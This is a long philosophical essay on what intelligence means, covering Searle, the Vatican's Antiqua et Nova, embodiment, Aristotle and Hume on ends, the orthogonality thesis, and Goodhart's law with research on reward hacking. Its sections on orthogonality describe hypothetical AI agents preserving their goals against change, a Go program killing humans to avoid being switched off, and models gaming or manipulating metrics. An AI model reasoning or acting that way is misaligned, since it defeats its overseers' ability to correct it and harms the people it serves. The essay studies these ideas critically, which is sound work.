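John Searle's 1980 argument also applies to compact programs. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he cannot read. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes and tell him which ones to send back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, so the people outside think that someone in the room understands Chinese, but Searle understands none of it. A computer also manipulates symbols according to rules, so he concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

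The usual reply is that Searle is only one component, and that the whole system of person, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know what any of the symbols meant. His critics think this begs the question, because the memorised program might understand Chinese even if the man running it did not. The thought experiment also appeals strongly to intuition, which may be unreliable about a rulebook that would take many lifetimes to follow.

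Legg and Hutter argue that understanding matters only to the extent that it affects measurable performance, and they do not try to settle whether the room understands. If understanding has no effect on performance, they consider it of no practical concern and are not sure how anyone would define it. If it has an effect, universal intelligence already measures it in part, because the formula covers performance in all well-defined situations. They say the same about consciousness, emotion and free will, but add that calling these irrelevant to their goal does not mean denying that they exist.

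This reply explains the purpose of their measure. They want to build powerful and flexible machines, so they can reasonably ignore anything that makes no difference to performance. But the reply leaves open whether anything else deserves the name "intelligence", because a difference that no test can detect may still be real and important. Suppose a drug paralyses patients during surgery and erases their memory of it but does not stop the pain, and that no instrument can detect the pain. Doctors could not tell these patients from others who had felt nothing, yet the difference would matter a great deal. Pain is not intelligence, so the example doesn't prove that experience is part of intelligence, but it does show that the lack of a measurable effect is, in general, a poor reason to dismiss a property.

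The reply also depends on performance being identical in every environment, which no real test can establish. Suppose two programs diagnose the same 1,000 X-rays equally well, but one has learned what tumours look like and the other has learned to recognise the scanner at the hospital with the most cancer cases. They will perform very differently at a new hospital. Anyone choosing between them therefore has a good reason to examine how they work, even if performance is all they care about. In this everyday sense, people infer understanding from a system's inner workings to predict results they have not yet seen.

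### The Vatican's account of the whole person

The Vatican's January 2025 note *Antiqua et Nova* makes the best-known religious case against the functional definition. It criticises the assumption that "intelligence" means the same thing in people and machines. According to the note, human intelligence is a faculty of the whole person, whereas researchers judge AI by whether it produces appropriate responses, regardless of how it does so. The note calls this approach reductive and concludes that AI can perform tasks but does not have "the ability to think".

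The note's examples of human intelligence include an artisan who sees a form in raw material that others miss, and a friend who knows the right word to say. People develop such abilities gradually, through their senses, emotions, relationships and personal history, and may learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset. AI learns from data, which may include records of such experiences. The Vatican also warns that treating human and artificial intelligence as too similar could lead people to value one another by the work they can do.

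The note is mainly for people who teach the Catholic faith, but readers who do not share that faith can accept much of it.

| Claim | Does it depend on theology? |
|---|---|
| AI researchers judge systems by their responses | No. Legg and Hutter call their own approach "unabashedly functional" |
| People develop intelligence through their bodies and relationships | No. Psychology and ordinary experience support it |
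| A person's worth does not depend on ability | The Vatican bases it on creation in God's image, but secular defenders of human rights also accept it |
| Intelligence in its fullest sense includes delight in what is true and good | Partly. A non-believer can value truth for its own sake, but not as something that leads to God |
| The human intellect transcends the material world through the soul | Yes, or at least on a philosophical argument for something like a soul |
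| The love within the Trinity is the ultimate basis of human relationships | Yes |

The Vatican's claims that do not depend on theology describe human intelligence well, but they do not show that machines cannot think. Aircraft fly without flapping their wings, and there might likewise be more than one way to think. For a reader who doesn't believe in the soul, the Vatican's conclusion depends on whether thought requires a body and a life among other people, or whether these are only how humans came to be capable of it.

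The Vatican words some of its claims more cautiously than others. It says AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which leaves room for change, but it treats authentic empathy as something AI can only simulate. In the Catholic magazine Commonweal, Thomas Banchoff (2025) finds the distinction between human and machine intelligence convincing for now, but he allows that the gap may close if people someday explain consciousness and free will in material terms and reproduce them in machines.

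### Bodies, survival and grounding

Supporters of the embodied and enactive views offer a secular argument that life and intelligence are linked. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things as systems that continually produce and maintain themselves, and regarded this process as a form of cognition. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio argued that human reasoning depends on the feelings by which the body regulates itself. A bacterium that swims towards sugar, for example, will die if it fails to find food, so sugar is good for the bacterium whether or not anyone judges it to be. A thermostat also keeps something within limits, but it has nothing at stake when the room gets cold. On this view, an AI system's reward matters only to the people who chose it, unlike the goals of a living thing, which matter to the living thing itself.

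Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, disagree. By embodiment they mean being present in physical space. By grounding they mean whatever gives symbols a consistent meaning by connecting them to something outside the symbols themselves. They then define intelligence as having four properties and argue that a program without a body could have each one:

| Property | What it requires, according to Ma and Narayanan |
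|---|---|
| Motivation | Grounding, because something outside the symbols must make some states better than others |
| Prediction | Neither grounding nor a body, since language models learn to predict text from text alone |
| Understanding causes | Acting in an environment with consistent rules and observing what changes |
| Learning from experience | Grounded feedback about which results are better, and a method of improving |

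They see survival as simply a very difficult, long-term goal in a complicated environment. If the goals in a digital environment were difficult enough, an agent there could need just as much intelligence. Their example is a language model that has to earn a certain amount of money online by a deadline. It can write its own tools, sell software and compare how much each method earns. A human helper transfers money and gets past checks that block bots, but contributes no ideas.

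Ma and Narayanan make a good case against the claim that only a body can connect symbols to anything. A program that edits a file and then finds that another program has stopped working has learned something about cause and effect without touching a physical object. They concede that digital environments may be too simple in practice, and expect artificial intelligence to arise first in systems with bodies. They also concede that physical intuition may require a body, but deny that intelligence requires physical intuition.

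Their argument is less effective against the enactive view because their definition leaves out what that view considers essential. They classify emotion and consciousness as human properties and say that an "uncaring computer algorithm" could be intelligent if it achieved its goals. Their agent has motivation in the sense that it ranks some states above others, but its human partner supplies the ranking. Running out of money would be a failure by the human's standard, but it is unclear in what sense it would be bad for the agent. An enactivist can therefore accept everything they say about grounding and still deny that the agent has goals of its own. Their four properties do not settle the remaining dispute over whether intelligence requires that anything matter to the system.

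### What the mathematics of 2026 changes

Since the Vatican published its note, AI has produced new mathematics on a large scale. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026) that the company withdrew three of them over a sign error. In November, a research system run by the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) says the system found the proof on the third day of its run.

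These results rule out the explanation that AI succeeds only by looking up stored answers, as Block's machine does. That machine needs programmers who have already worked out the answers, and nobody had an answer to the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The system may well have combined techniques from papers it was trained on, but human mathematicians do that too. If thinking means reasoning from what is known to something new and correct, AI can think.

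The Vatican uses a wider meaning of intelligence, following Thomas Aquinas in treating *ratio*, step-by-step reasoning, and *intellectus*, the inward grasp of truth, as two aspects of one intelligence. The new proofs are excellent evidence that an AI system can do what *ratio* does. They cannot show whether the system also grasps truth inwardly, because a correct proof looks the same either way. Searle could say the same about understanding. Someone who accepts the Vatican's view might not be surprised by the proofs, since the Vatican describes AI as confined to a "logical-mathematical framework", and mathematics is where such a system should do best. The Vatican's suggestion that surprising insights set human intelligence apart is harder to defend.

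The results also count against the strongest version of the embodied view, which holds that a system without a body could not reason well about anything. Its supporters can reply that AI learned mathematics from people who had bodies and learned to count on their fingers. That may explain where the ability came from, but a system evidently does not need a body to use it.

In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that the proof checker Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have also gone through and understood it. The certificate was enough to show that the theorem is true, but the experts presumably wanted to know why it is true. A mathematician who knows why can explain it and use the idea elsewhere. Legg and Hutter would count explaining and reusing the idea as further kinds of performance, and AI may become very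 good at both.

Success in mathematics does not show whether a system has experiences, whether anything matters to it, or whether it can take part in a relationship. It also does not show that the system is equally capable elsewhere, since AI's abilities are uneven. Banchoff doubts that the Vatican's claim about empathy will remain true as AI becomes better at responding to emotion. Researchers could test part of that claim by comparing how grieving people feel after talking to a chatbot or to a friend. If the chatbot did as well, it would have the functional ability to console. The Vatican could still say that the friend shared the person's grief and the chatbot did not, and the test could not determine whether that was true.

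## Judging ends as well as means

Under the functional definition, an agent's intelligence depends only on how well it reaches its goal, whatever that goal is. A thief who plans a robbery well can be as intelligent as a surgeon who plans an operation well. Many people feel that an intelligence that cannot tell a good goal from a bad one lacks something. Philosophers have argued about this since ancient Greece, and it now matters for AI safety because some people hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would see that a harmful goal is not worth pursuing.

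### Cleverness and practical wisdom

Aristotle distinguished cleverness from practical wisdom in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, in the fourth century BC. Cleverness is the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set oneself. It deserves praise if the goal is noble, but it is "mere smartness" if the goal is bad. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and a correct view of what is worth aiming at. Aristotle says that a clever bad man who gets what he set out to get has in one sense deliberated correctly, but has "got for himself a great evil".

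Legg and Hutter's measure would give this man the same score as a good man who planned equally well. Aristotle would agree that the two are equally clever. The functional definition is close to his account of cleverness, extended to a very wide range of goals and environments.

Aristotle thought that virtue makes people aim at the right goals and practical wisdom makes them choose the right means, but that neither fully exists without the other. Practical wisdom is therefore more than cleverness combined with a list of approved goals. Someone with good impulses but no judgement is like a strong body without sight, which stumbles badly. Someone clever but wicked cannot see what is best, because wickedness causes people "to be deceived about the starting-points of action". Aristotle concluded that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

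Suppose a man asks a lawyer to help him win a lawsuit against his brother. A clever lawyer finds the winning argument, but a wise one might first ask whether the client still wants to win if it means the brothers never speak again. A defender of the functional definition can say that the wise lawyer is serving more of the client's goals, including the goal of keeping his family together. This explains much of what people call wisdom, but it doesn't cover a client who wants nothing except to ruin his brother, because the lawyer could then object only to the goal itself.

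### Reason in the service of desire

The Scottish philosopher David Hume denied that such an objection could come from reason. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A merchant who wants to pay a debt adds up his accounts to find out how much he owes, but his wish to pay doesn't come from the arithmetic. Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", using "passions" to mean desires and emotions of every kind.

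According to Hume, a passion can be unreasonable in only two ways. It may rest on a false belief, as when someone longs for a fruit that tastes bad, or it may lead someone to choose means that will not work. Otherwise, it is not contrary to reason even to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". He thought that a person with this preference would lack ordinary feelings, such as benevolence, but would make no error of reasoning. People believe that they judge their ends by reason, he argued, because some desires, such as kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reason.

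The German philosopher Max Horkheimer thought that a view like Hume's had taken over Western thought and done great damage. In *Eclipse of Reason*, Horkheimer (1947) called it subjective reason, which fits means to purposes people already take for granted. He contrasted it with the objective reason of Plato, Aristotle and the German idealists, who believed that thinking could discover which purposes are worth having. He described subjective reason as the ability to calculate probabilities and so to "coordinate the right means with a given end". Russell and Norvig's rational agent, which appeared nearly fifty years later, fits this description closely.

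Horkheimer feared that people who accept only subjective reason have no rational basis for preferring justice to injustice. If a powerful group would benefit from a dictatorship and has a real chance of setting one up, such people can rationally object only that the plan might endanger the group's interests.

Horkheimer accurately describes what instrumental reasoning leaves out, but he does not show that objective reason exists, since a view can have unwelcome consequences and still be true. Hume could answer that people oppose dictators because they care about the victims, and that they need no proof to care. Horkheimer's complaint is more persuasive as a warning that people who define reason as finding means may stop discussing ends, even though many disagreements about ends rest on factual mistakes that Hume thought reason could correct.

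### What intelligence tests leave out

Psychologists have found that IQ tests poorly measure even the means-finding part of rational thought. In *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich and West (2014) deny that the tests cover thinking itself. They note that critics usually accuse the tests of leaving out empathy, motivation or social skill, a complaint which suggests that thinking is covered. They divide rational thought into acting appropriately given one's goals and beliefs, and holding beliefs that fit the evidence, and common IQ tests measure neither directly.

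One of their examples involves a virus that infects 1 person in 1,000. A test detects every infection but gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. When asked how likely a randomly chosen person who tests positive is to have the virus, people most often answer 95%. The correct answer is about 2%, because in a group of 1,000 people, about 50 healthy people will test positive along with the one who is infected.

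In studies of university students, scores on probabilistic and scientific reasoning tasks correlated with intelligence at about 0.20 to 0.35, so differences in intelligence would account for only about 4–12% of the variation in scores. University students differ less in intelligence than the general population, which tends to lower correlations, but Stanovich and West say that large gaps between intelligence and rationality are still possible after correcting for this. Intelligence has even less to do with myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in favour of one's own opinions. Stanovich, West and Toplak report in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013) that the size of this bias has very little relation to intelligence.

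These findings count against IQ tests more than against the functional definition. Someone who misreads medical results or ignores unwelcome evidence will achieve fewer goals, so a good functional measure would already penalise these errors. The findings also do not show how well anyone judges whether a goal is worth having. In *Meta-Rationality in Cognitive Science*, Stanovich (2015) argues separately for a broader kind of rationality that does not take a person's current desires and goals as given.

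*A Plea for Broad Rationality* (Progress Focused, 2016) gives the example of a politician who spreads fear to replace democracy with a dictatorship. If spreading fear works, the politician is rational in the thin sense, which considers only beliefs and means. A broad theory would also evaluate the aim.

People can evaluate their own aims partly because they have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be free of the craving. In a passage quoted in the online post *Stanovich on CEV*, Stanovich compares this kind of self-revision to repairing a boat at sea, where the sailors stand on some planks while they replace others. The method can work, but it can also fail, because they may be standing on a rotten plank. In the same way, a young man who grew up in a violent movement might use its ideals to criticise his remaining pity for its victims.

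### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the separation between ability and aims to AI. His orthogonality thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal", meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on an island, calculate digits of pi or make as many paperclips as possible.

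Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. He also warned against assuming that other minds resemble ours. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their minds are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds.

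People use the thesis to support three claims, which need different evidence:

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| A highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal | The definition of intelligence, if nothing in it restricts goals |
| Engineers can build such a system | A way to give a capable system a chosen goal that it then keeps |
| Training is likely to produce such a system with a harmful goal | Evidence about the goals that actual training methods produce |

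The first claim nearly follows from the functional definition. A satellite navigation program needs the same skill to find the fastest route to a hospital as to a house that the driver intends to burgle. A more general planner could likewise search for ways to reach any goal it could represent. If intelligence means only this skill, we can infer almost nothing about a system's goals from its high intelligence. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) makes this condition explicit. Sophisticated reasoning about means does not guarantee the wisdom and benevolence that people expect intelligence to bring.

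The second claim does not follow. Bostrom says in a footnote that even if almost every combination is logically possible, it might not be easy to give a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans. He also says that an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This is plausible for a program whose designers write its goal into the code, but less clearly true of a language model, because its developers shape its behaviour through training and have no separate place to write a goal.

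The third claim is even further from the definition. Showing that an intelligent system could have almost any goal tells us very little about which goals it is likely to have. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers on AI risk defend the modest claim about possibility and then rely on a stronger one about likelihood, which makes hostile AI seem more probable than their argument justifies. This is a fair criticism of anyone who predicts disaster directly from the thesis. Still, the thesis means that we cannot infer good intentions from high intelligence alone.

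### Whether a general intelligence would reconsider its goals

Some philosophers think the argument for AI risk depends on changing the meaning of "intelligence" halfway through. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence.

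They argue that intelligence in the first premise has to be general, meaning everything the human mind can do and more of it. Humans can think about their goals and change them for ethical reasons, so a superintelligence could presumably do so too. In the second premise, intelligence is only instrumental, the ability to reach whatever goal one has. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion does not follow.

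Müller and Cannon imagine a greatly improved Go program. In the usual stories about AI risk, such a program works out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They ask why it would never also conclude that "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". A program that considers only the board threatens nobody, but they think one that can look beyond the board should be able to examine its own goals too. An adult playing chess with a child, for example, can see that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and may let the child win.

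The mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that a superintelligent system could think about its goals, but doubts that it would often change them. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) points out that judging one goal better than another requires a standard. Suppose a machine whose goal is to maximise paperclips considers switching to preserving ecosystems. While it is deciding, its goal is still paperclips, so it compares how many paperclips each choice would produce, and keeping the old goal would nearly always produce more. Bostrom had similarly argued that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future, which gives it a reason to prevent changes to them.

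Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the machine and every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the machine agrees, the other AI will build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The machine changes its goal because this produces more paperclips, so the old goal still determines the outcome.

He gives a similar answer about the Go program. The program could consider the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal, but might correctly reject it. Intelligence includes avoiding false beliefs, such as the belief that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the claim about promises is false whenever keeping the promise makes no difference to the number of wins.

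This suggests that the line between the program's thoughts is less arbitrary than Müller and Cannon believe. Being turned off would prevent the program from winning. This is a fact about means, and a program can discover such facts by considering more of the world. It could also discover that killing people causes suffering. But neither discovery shows that anything matters more than winning, unless the program already cares about something else or there are moral facts that do not depend on what it cares about. The adult who lets the child win has not abandoned a final goal, since enjoying the game together always mattered more to the adult than winning.

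However, Häggström's argument works best for an agent with one clear final goal. People have many goals, often vague and conflicting, so they can judge some by others. In Stanovich's comparison, they have several planks to stand on. Häggström attributes human flexibility to confusion about our final goals. Even if he is right, a system trained on many tasks and a vast range of human writing might resemble a confused person more than a paperclip maximiser. Reflection might then lead it to drop a harmful goal, or a good one that conflicted with the rest.

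Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable instrumental system could cause great damage if people design or use it badly. But they deny that such a system would be a general superintelligence, and they think controlling it would be a very different problem from controlling a superintelligence.

### Moral truth and motivation

Häggström's argument assumes that "better" must mean better by the standard of the agent's own goals. Moral realists disagree, because they think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants. A sufficiently rational agent might then discover that killing people is wrong, and stop. Häggström admits that this could defeat his argument, but says that it would require three things:

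1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

Philosophers dispute all three conditions. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a forum post that defends the realist objection, gives moral realism a probability of about 85%. If, for illustration, the second condition has an even chance given the first, and the third has an even chance given the first two, the probability of all three is about 21%. Someone can therefore be fairly confident that moral truths exist and still doubt that they would restrain a powerful machine.

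The third condition is especially doubtful, since knowing what is right need not motivate anyone to do it. Häggström expects that the Go program could work out that killing all humans would violate the Ten Commandments and disregard this, because its goal is to win at Go. He finds it more plausible that the program would hold back if the commandments were the objectively true morality, but only if knowing the true morality compels an intelligent agent to obey it. Immanuel Kant held that greater rationality brings both clearer moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it. Ordinary experience gives this view only limited support, since people often know that they ought to visit a lonely relative and stay at home anyway. A Kantian can reply that they feel some motive to go, but a weak motive would not stop a dangerous system. Bostrom notes that his thesis could hold even if moral beliefs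 do motivate, as long as an agent can have stronger desires that override this motivation.

Bostrom also discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day, though when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on whether it is, because the man might still be excellent at planning, and would presumably schedule painful dental work for Tuesdays. Similarly, an agent might reason brilliantly about means but lack whatever faculty people need to grasp moral truth.

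Someone who believes in real goodness can accept this possibility, as Aristotle did in describing the clever bad man. Aristotle thought that the man's character kept him from seeing what is best, and that better calculation would not fix this. Moral realism by itself is therefore compatible with the first claim in the orthogonality debate. Only a stronger view contradicts that claim, namely that intelligence leads an agent both to know what is right and to do it.

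Even that stronger view might not protect people, because nobody knows what the moral truth would require. If only the total amount of pleasure matters, a superintelligence that acted morally might turn human bodies into matter that produces more pleasure. Häggström quotes a compromise that Bostrom suggested in 2014, in which humans let almost the whole accessible universe become such matter but keep the Milky Way for themselves and other animals.

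### Intelligence that develops together with values

Another objection comes from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who argues in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022) that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a pure intelligence whose goals are inserted from outside. In humans, intelligence is closely tied to goals, values, a sense of self and a particular culture. She thinks a generally intelligent machine would probably have to develop its goals through a social and cultural upbringing of its own.

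Mitchell's argument challenges the claim that engineers can give a powerful system any goal they choose. It has less force against the claim about logical possibility, because human minds are only a small sample of possible minds. An upbringing also does not guarantee good values, since some intelligent people have become tyrants. The AI systems that proved new theorems in 2026 had no childhood or family, so a very capable intelligence does not need a human upbringing. But they may have had a partial substitute, since developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing.

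Building on this fact, Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models because they learn knowledge and values together. Animals evolved both for the same purpose, to stay alive and reproduce. A bitter taste, for example, is both an unpleasant feeling and a prediction that the food may be poisonous. Language models learn from people's writing, which reflects what people approve of as well as what they know. A model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will therefore choose a word such as "wrong". If someone asks for a design that maximises paperclip production, it will not propose using human flesh as a raw material.

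He also argues that intelligence needs values to work at all. A chess player has about 30 moves available at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, which gives roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences. No computer could examine them all, and the real world offers far more possibilities than chess. An agent has to ignore almost everything and concentrate on what is relevant, a difficulty AI researchers call the frame problem. Heylighen thinks values do this filtering. An agent that evaluated everything by its contribution to paperclip production would be overwhelmed by the number of possible obstacles, from termites to sunspots, and could never carry out a plan to remove them all.

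Chess itself shows the flaw in this part of the argument. AlphaZero plays chess far better than any human without examining every sequence, because it has learned which moves are promising. It learned this from the results of games, not from human morality. AlphaZero prefers some positions to others, so it has values in Heylighen's sense of systematic preferences. A capable agent may need such preferences to decide what deserves attention, but they do not have to include kindness or respect for life. A paperclip maximiser could also be dangerous without removing every possible obstacle, as long as it dealt with enough of them.

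Heylighen's point about training data is stronger. Engineers do not choose a language model's goals at random from all possible goals, so the fact that most possible goals are inhuman doesn't show that training is likely to give a model one. Learning from people probably makes some goals much more likely than others.

The likely goals are not necessarily good. Human writing includes propaganda, crime novels and the speeches of dictators, and a model that predicts such writing well has to learn how cruel and dishonest people think. Heylighen expects models to give ethical answers by default, but also says that developers must train them to refuse requests for help with bombs or blackmail. He argues that models take their goals from users and have none of their own. Yet if the same model can help a nurse plan a shift and, without safeguards, help a criminal plan a fraud, its ability is separable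 from the ends it serves, as the functional definition assumes.

A position between the extremes may suit trained systems better. Häggström, following a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, considers where an agent's goals might settle if it kept revising them. The orthogonality thesis suggests they could settle almost anywhere, while the strongest form of moral realism allows only one place. There might instead be a limited number of stable sets of goals, some much better for people than others. Developers would then have to make sure a system started close enough to a good one. Only studies of actual systems can show whether training on human writing achieves this, particularly when developers then train the same models to score highly on tasks.

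### What a different definition would settle

One response is to change the definition so that a system counts as intelligent only if it also judges well which goals are worth pursuing. This would bring the technical meaning closer to how many people use the word, including the Luo villagers who counted respect and care for others as part of intelligence. Companies would find it harder to present a high test score as evidence of good judgement. The change would also make the orthogonality thesis false, because a paperclip maximiser, however capable, would no longer count as intelligent.

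Widening the definition of intelligence to include judging ends would not change how well the maximiser's plans work. Bostrom concentrates on instrumental reasoning because he wants to predict what different systems would do, and a system that fails every standard of wisdom or morality may still have great influence on the world. Anyone who adopts the wider definition therefore needs another word for the ability to reach goals, such as Aristotle's "cleverness". They would then have to ask whether very clever systems are dangerous, and they would need the same evidence to answer.

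The wider definition could even make a dangerous system look safe. Suppose a developer argues that truly intelligent systems have good values, that its next model will be more intelligent than any before it, and that the model's values will therefore be good. The first premise is true by definition if intelligence includes wisdom about ends. The second probably rests on tests of mathematics, programming and problem-solving, which measure cleverness. The developer would be using "intelligent" in two different senses, which is the mistake Müller and Cannon attribute to the argument for AI risk.

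## How optimising an incomplete metric can harm what it omits

The metric a designer gives a system usually omits some of what people care about, because nobody can list or measure all of it. The omission may do little harm while the system is weak. Several researchers have found that as the system gets better at raising the metric, people may gain at first and then lose.

### Taking resources from what the metric omits

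In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who depends on a robot to improve the world. The person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the robot's metric covers only some of these attributes. Resources are limited, so not every combination of attributes is possible. The robot changes the world gradually and eventually raises the metric as high as possible.

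Once the robot has used up the spare resources, it can raise a recorded attribute only by taking resources from something else, and taking them from an omitted attribute does not lower the metric. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum.

Suppose a village has 10 units of water a day. It uses *a* units on its farm and *b* units for drinking, and the true utility to the villagers is ln(a) + ln(b). The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly as the amount grows and falls without limit as it approaches zero. The robot's metric is *a* alone. At the start, the farm gets 1 unit, the villagers drink 5, and 4 go unused. The last column of the table replaces the logarithms with square roots.

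| Farm water (a), the metric | Drinking water (b) | Utility, ln(a) + ln(b) | Utility, √a + √b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 4.00 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 | 3.26 |
| 10 | 0 | falls without limit | 3.16 |

If the robot uses the spare water first, the villagers' utility doubles before the robot starts taking their drinking water. Raising the metric from 9 to 9.99, an 11% improvement, then lowers utility from 2.20 to −2.30.

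Square roots would suit a village where *b* was water for ornamental gardens. Utility still peaks at (5, 5), but it ends at 3.16, only slightly below where it started. Both versions have diminishing returns. They give different results because √b can't fall below zero, while ln(b) has no lowest value. With square roots, whether the village ends up worse off depends on where it starts. A village that began with 1 unit for each use would have a utility of 2, and would gain even if the robot took all the garden water. With logarithms, a village would end up worse off from any starting point.

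Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which fully optimising any fixed, incomplete metric brings utility down to a chosen level or below, whatever method the robot uses. The level can be arbitrarily low, provided both conditions hold for it. The first is that the possible states with at least the chosen utility form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. The theorem applies to the village if the attributes are ln(a) and ln(b), since neither has a lower limit. If the attributes are √a and √b, neither can fall below zero, so the second condition fails for every utility level below 3.16.

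Most real losses also have a limit. With too little drinking water, however, the limit is death, and no amount of farm water would make up for that, so it is reasonable to treat the loss as unlimited.

The same pattern appears in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of their four values. Because users have limited attention, the squares of these values can add up to at most 100. Setting each value to 5 gives a total of 20. If the metric covers only revenue and engagement, and the other two fall to zero, the total is about 14. In their simulation, utility rises, levels off and then falls as the system optimises the metric, whichever two attributes the metric includes.

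The theorem fits current training only partly. It assumes that the metric never changes and that the robot keeps optimising until the metric can go no higher. Developers stop training long before that and revise their metrics when they notice problems. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under further assumptions, well-timed revisions can keep utility rising. But revising a metric helps only if people notice the loss in time, and they are least likely to notice losses in things they don't measure.

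### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a similar problem in British monetary policy. He wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern usually breaks down when someone tries to use it for control (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). Goodhart's law now usually refers to the broader idea that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once it becomes a target.

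This can happen for different reasons. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four:

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high metric also selects for lucky errors | A team that picks basketball players by height alone gets players who are less good than their height suggests |
| Extremal | The usual relationship between metric and goal breaks down at extreme values | A wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits |
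| Causal | Someone raises the metric in a way that does not affect the goal | A model writes longer answers because good answers tend to be long |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals manipulates the metric | People breed cobras to collect a reward for dead ones |

Regressional failure happens whenever a metric is imperfect, but it is fairly harmless. Suppose ability and luck contribute equally to the variation in applicants' test scores, and both follow a bell curve. Applicants who score 20 points above the mean will then average only 10 points above it in ability. The employer will be disappointed but should still hire the highest scorer.

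Extremal failure is more dangerous because ordinary experience gives no warning of it. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the two to that between interpolation and extrapolation. The village is an extremal case. While there is spare water, farm water and utility rise together, so anyone who had watched only this stage would think farm water an excellent metric.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of long answers. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so the reward model may learn to favour length. Selecting answers by this score then produces longer ones that are no better. The researchers did not expect adversarial failure, in which a model deliberately manipulates the metric, because their models were too weak to do this. They warned that their findings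 might stop holding once models became capable of it.

The cobra story comes from colonial India and may not be true. In the story, the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras to reduce their number, but ended up with more. The people who bred cobras to collect the reward understood the metric but didn't share the goal behind it.

### Metrics that never conflict with what people value

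A designer might hope to avoid all this by choosing a simple metric that never conflicts with what people value. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, investigated whether such metrics exist. They compared a true reward, which captures everything the designer cares about, with a proxy, a metric that stands in for it. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. If J₁(π) is the expected true reward of a policy π and J₂(π) is its expected proxy reward, the two rewards are hackable when there are policies π and π′ such that:

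J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, switching from π′ to π would raise the proxy and lower the true reward.

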